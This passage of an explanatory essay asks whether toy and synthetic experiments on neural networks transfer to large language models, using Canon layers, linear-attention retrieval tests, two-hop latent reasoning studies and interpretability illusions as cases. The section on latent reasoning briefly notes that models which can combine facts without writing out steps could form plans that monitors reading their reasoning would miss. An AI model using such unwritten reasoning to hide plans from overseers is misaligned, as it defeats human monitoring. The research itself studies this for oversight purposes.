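h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃,

where the w's are learned and ⊙ is again entry-by-entry multiplication. In "Ada Lovelace", for example, the vector for "Lovelace" receives part of the vector for "Ada", which a previous-token head would otherwise have to copy there.

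The idea came from training networks with under 100 million parameters on synthetic tasks. These networks are much larger than most toy models, but their data come from known rules. The same experiments led to predictions about linear models, which are alternatives to the transformer that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested the predictions by training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. An earlier test used 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

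| Prediction from synthetic tasks | Earlier, smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Match, but all differences within noise | Match up to 8 billion parameters |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from their input | Gap, but less convincing | Clear gap |
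| Linear models learn to combine several facts more slowly | All models failed | No model reliably beat guessing |

### A measure that can show the effect

To test the claim that Canon layers help language models, a researcher needs to choose a score and decide what difference would count. Allen-Zhu used the average of 13 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. In the smaller test, the gains from Canon layers were generally smaller than the differences between random starts, but in the larger one, transformers gained 0.8 to 1.5 points. The smaller test had been too insensitive to detect the gain. A researcher can check for this problem in advance by training the same model from several random starts. If the scores vary by more than the predicted gain, a null result is weak evidence against the prediction.

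A measure can also fail because the task is too hard for every model. To test whether models can combine facts, Allen-Zhu gave them three people's birth years, told them which of these people shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked when one of the others was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33%, and nearly every model scored within five points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, a difference in the predicted direction, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage.

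Allen-Zhu concludes that synthetic tasks are now better for comparing designs on such skills, since they reveal differences that training on natural text does not. They are certainly more sensitive, but they can still rank designs wrongly for natural text. For combining facts, nobody can check the ranking until models trained on natural text learn that skill.

### Assumptions that can be measured

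The prediction that a simple linear model will match an elaborate one assumes that the two differ only in how they update their memory, but their usual versions also differ in memory size. For a network of width d, the standard settings give the three linear designs in the study memories of 256d, 384d and 512d numbers per block, so one design could outperform another because it has twice the memory. Allen-Zhu gave all three designs 256d, the same division of parameters, and the same training data in the same order.

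The retrieval prediction needs different checks. In the test, a model reads five people's birth years, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and must give the first person's. Every model scored at least 99.1% without the unrelated text, so failures are unlikely to come from misunderstanding the question. Lack of memory is also an unlikely cause, because each block can store 256d numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu suggests instead that linear models are slow to learn what to keep while processing other text.

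Researchers should also check that the comparison model is well tuned, because a new design can easily beat one that isn't. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher than a similar one that Nvidia trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

Some assumptions still can't be checked, such as those about how sparse or correlated a language model's features are. Writing them down at least shows which explanations remain possible if the prediction fails.

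### One change at a time

If a result disappears when a researcher moves straight from a toy model to a large one, any of the many differences between the two could be responsible. Adding those differences to the toy model separately shows which one makes the result disappear.

The retrieval test varies the amount of unrelated text. At 8 billion parameters, the linear models scored between 94.9% and 98.2% with 500 tokens of it. With 2,000 tokens the best of them scored 68.2%, and with 4,000 it scored 50.2%, compared with 94.6% for the transformer with Canon layers. Scores also depend on the kind of fact the model has to find. In a standard retrieval test, it has to find an artificial sentence about a "magic number", and at about 500 tokens every model in the study scored at least 99.4%. Such a sentence stands out from the surrounding text more than a birth year does, so a researcher who used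 only the standard test would have missed the predicted weakness.

The main result was tested less carefully. The larger test differed from the smaller one in both the number of training tokens and the collection of text, and Allen-Zhu says either change could have made the gain from Canon layers visible. Training on the smaller test's text for a trillion tokens would help separate the two effects. Such a run takes about 7,000 hours on a single high-end chip for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 40,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

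### A rival explanation and a control

Gated linear attention, the simplest linear model in the study, fades its old memory and adds each new item. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate model, first looks up what the memory returns for that item and adds only the correction. For example, if the memory returns 3 and the new value is 5, addition without fading gives 8, while a full correction adds 2 and gives 5.

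Without Canon layers, an improved version of Gated DeltaNet beat an improved version of gated linear attention at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. Correcting the memory may have helped, or the correction step may have mainly made the last few tokens easier to retrieve, which any other form of local mixing would do as well.

Adding Canon layers to both models can distinguish the two explanations. Gated DeltaNet should keep its lead if the correction itself is valuable, but lose it if the correction mostly provides access to nearby tokens. Allen-Zhu found that with these layers the two models came within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their training losses nearly coincided. Without this control, researchers would have credited the correction step with a benefit that a much simpler mechanism can provide.

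On one benchmark, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Gated DeltaNet still led by 1.0 point at 8 billion parameters and 1.3 at 3 billion. But MMLU scores vary by 2 to 3 points from one stage of training to the next, so this is weak evidence that the correction does something more. The correction also gave no consistent advantage on the retrieval test, where one would most expect it to help.

### Intervening in the real model

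A pattern in a large model may match one in the toy model without having the same effect. The periodic number patterns in an LSTM were stronger than those in a transformer, yet a probe couldn't read the last digit from them. Intervening on the supposed cause tests whether it makes a difference.

To test a claim about a trained network's mechanism, researchers usually change its activations or weights, as in the experiment that moved the sum 14 into a question about months. The claim about Canon layers concerns learning, so researchers have to intervene before training. Allen-Zhu trained eight pairs of transformers, with and without the Canon recipe, using the same data, random initialization and schedule within each pair. The version with the recipe scored higher in all eight pairs. If the recipe made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256.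 At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary one's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer training tokens.

But the recipe also changes how the transformer encodes token positions, so we can't tell from these pairs how much of the gain comes from the layers. For the linear models, the recipe only adds layers. Gated linear attention gained 2.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.2 at 3 billion and 0.4 at 8 billion. So the layers seem to help by themselves, but in this design the benefit shrank as the models grew.

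### When failure on synthetic facts misleads

The danger in all these examples is mostly that a toy result won't hold in larger models, but synthetic data can also make an ability look absent when models have it. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied whether language models can combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. The answer matters for oversight because if models had to write down even such simple reasoning, people could catch harmful plans by reading what they write.

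Researchers trained four existing language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. No model could have memorized the answer beforehand, because the people didn't exist. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models to combine facts. The other 243 pairs were for testing.

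The models learned the single facts and usually gave the right answers to questions that combined them when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could measure the loss for only two of the models, and in both it was nearly the same on the right answers as on answers shuffled among the questions.

The order in which the network stores the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A transformer runs through its layers once, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%, not at chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first kind of fact into the early layers and the second kind into later ones, but accuracy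 stayed at chance. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse didn't help either, because the model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Language models' failure to combine two invented facts without writing any steps was specific to that setting. When the researchers replaced one of the invented facts with a real one, Llama 3 8B could combine the separately learned facts, though not reliably. They taught it, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing any steps. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it would have scored around 65% even if it had combined facts perfectly.

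Balesni and colleagues suggested that training on a new fact teaches the model to output "Hay" but not to use Hay as the starting point for another lookup. An intervention in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this explanation. Fine-tuning wrote new facts near the output, while the second lookup read the middle layers. When the researchers inserted the model's own representation of the right entity into those layers, the second lookup largely worked again. They also developed a training method that overcomes the failure on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark. The 2026 paper's models had at first failed even when the second fact was real. However, they were learning a new nationality for someone who already had one, and the second lookup still used the old country. The fictional people in Balesni and colleagues' experiments had no old fact to interfere, which may explain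 why the results differed.

In other synthetic experiments, success depended on different conditions. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models that recalled 97% of single facts but failed to combine them. Extra training data helped only for people who had appeared in pretraining text that combined facts. This could be why the middle step worked when it was a real programming language but not when it was an invented spouse.

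Controlled studies of how networks combine two facts usually train them to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. A standard transformer answered almost none of their questions. They then designed a network that runs its layers twice and passes the intermediate entity to the second run as if it were a word. Two of its three variants did almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When trained on every token, the network improved at first and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts. Testing only with the usual answer-only training would therefore have made the design look too promising for language models.

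More capable models do much better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions chosen to make memorized answers unlikely, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of the three-step questions. The failures with invented facts were therefore a poor guide to what larger models could do with facts from pretraining.

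### A simplified network on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often explain a network by describing a simpler version of it, such as a plot of its activations along the two or three directions in which they vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a simplified version still behaves like the original on new kinds of input.

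In one experiment, researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "[()]{}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The networks seemed to do this by working out the nesting depth in the first layer and using it in the second to attend to the right bracket.

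Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer by keeping only the four most important directions of the vectors that determine where it attends. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which remained almost perfect. The researchers chose the four directions using a sample of training strings, so a direction along which the vectors hardly varied in that sample could still be important for other strings.

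Simplifying can also make a network look better than it is. In another simplified version, the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

Friedman and colleagues found the same problem beyond brackets. They trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code, then tested them on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. The simplified versions were again less faithful on the unfamiliar code. The gap tended to be larger when a prediction required using one particular feature precisely than when many nearby clues supported the same answer.

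Given these results, an explanation of a toy network may hold only for the inputs used to find it, and so may the matching explanation of a large model. Researchers should therefore test transfer by comparing the two on inputs that neither was fitted to.

### The dispute over toy work

Critics argue that toy problems in interpretability are easier in kind, not just smaller. A person can work out by hand how a small network adds numbers, but explaining a large model would require automating that work. They say analysing small networks by hand brings researchers no closer to automating it, just as writing short programs by hand brings nobody closer to software that writes programs. They also say toy work should eventually produce tools that compete with other methods, and that years of studying small circuits have shown no clear trend towards this. A milder criticism is that some researchers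 develop elegant theories of toy models without planning to check them in real ones.

Defenders of toy models reply that young sciences usually start with systems simple enough to understand. Geneticists worked out basic rules of inheritance in peas, and medical researchers test drugs in mice even though many of those drugs later fail in people. These examples justify starting small, but researchers can expect some mouse results to carry over because mice and people share most of their biology through common ancestry, while a toy network and a language model may share only an architecture and a training method.

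Neuroscientists have a similar debate about simple models. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, observe that their field has tended to favour data-based models that make specific predictions. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* defends much simpler ones. It points out that many laboratory tasks reduce behaviour to a choice between two levers or a response to a flash of light, and networks with one to four neurons can solve many of these tasks. Researchers have nevertheless modelled people's behaviour in such tasks with a language model of more than 70 billion parameters, which is hard to understand.

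The essay also gives an example of a toy model that led to a usable tool. Researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one part at a time gives a misleading account of how a network works. They developed a method for silencing parts in combination and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters. According to the essay, though, some phenomena appear only in larger networks, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects in deep vision networks.

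The Transmitter also argues that if a method fails in a toy model, it is hard to see why the problem would vanish at scale. This is often a good reason to abandon a method, but it should be applied with some caution, because in the results on combining facts, changing one artificial property of the setting turned failure into partial success.

Canon layers are also evidence against the critics, since they came from synthetic tasks and improved competitive language models. They raised the score of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model on ten benchmarks from about 62.6 to about 63.6. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.2 with about 15 times as much training data, but Allen-Zhu's model nearly matched that without Canon layers, so most of its efficiency must come from something else, such as better data. Canon layers are a way of building models rather than interpreting them, so they don't answer the complaint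 about interpretability tools.

### Explaining how something is possible

The disagreement is partly about what kind of explanation a toy model provides. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it actually happens. Whether a toy model can explain how something actually happens depends partly on whether the model is based on a well-tested theory.

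A model of one planet orbiting the Sun leaves out the other planets, but it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, which specifies how to add them and calculate a more accurate orbit. The simple model is therefore approximately true of the real planet, and physicists can work out what it omits. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded.

In one version of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two groups of people live on a grid, and anyone with fewer than about 30% neighbours of their own group moves to an empty spot nearby. The grid soon divides into separate areas, although nobody wanted to live in a segregated city. The model shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, but it can't show that this process segregated Chicago. Income, education and open racism may have mattered more there, and no theory specifies how to add them to the model.

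Most toy models of neural networks resemble Schelling's in this respect. Simon and colleagues compared the solvable ones to the harmonic oscillator. Physicists can use mechanics to correct the oscillator for what it leaves out, but deep learning has no equally well-tested theory for correcting a toy network that leaves out correlated features or extra layers, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each omission changes. Toy networks have one advantage over Schelling's grid, which only represents a city. As Elhage and colleagues noted, toy networks are themselves neural networks.

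Reutlinger and colleagues think explanations of what is possible are valuable in themselves. Such explanations can refute a claim that something is impossible and suggest a more realistic model. For example, an early model of income distribution assumed that people exchange all their money whenever they trade. Letting them save some of it made the model fit real data better.

Realism can also make a model harder to grasp. A sociologist's model of youth unemployment in Stockholm had 87,924 simulated people, with characteristics taken from population data. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that any researcher could grasp such a model as a whole, which they think is necessary for understanding. This is another reason to add realistic properties to a toy network one at a time and keep only those that change the result.

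*Case Study: Superposition*, a page in an online framework for judging interpretability claims, also rates toy and real networks separately. It rates the theory of superposition as validated in toy models but somewhere between "proposed" and "causally suggestive" in real ones. External validity, which includes whether the result holds in other kinds of network, is rated "strong" for toy models and "weak" for real ones. Real models are rated lower mainly because a large number of SAE latents doesn't prove superposition. The number could also result from the choice of dictionary size or from the model storing the same information in several places.

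A missing experiment would test whether interference between features works the same way in language models as in toy models. In a toy model, researchers can use the overlaps between feature directions to predict how much strengthening one feature will change the readings of the others. In a language model, they could strengthen one sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent by different amounts and measure both the intended effect and the side effects. If interference works as it does in the toy model, the side effects should be largest for the latents whose directions overlap most with that of the strengthened latent. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because later layers might correct the interference before it reaches the output.
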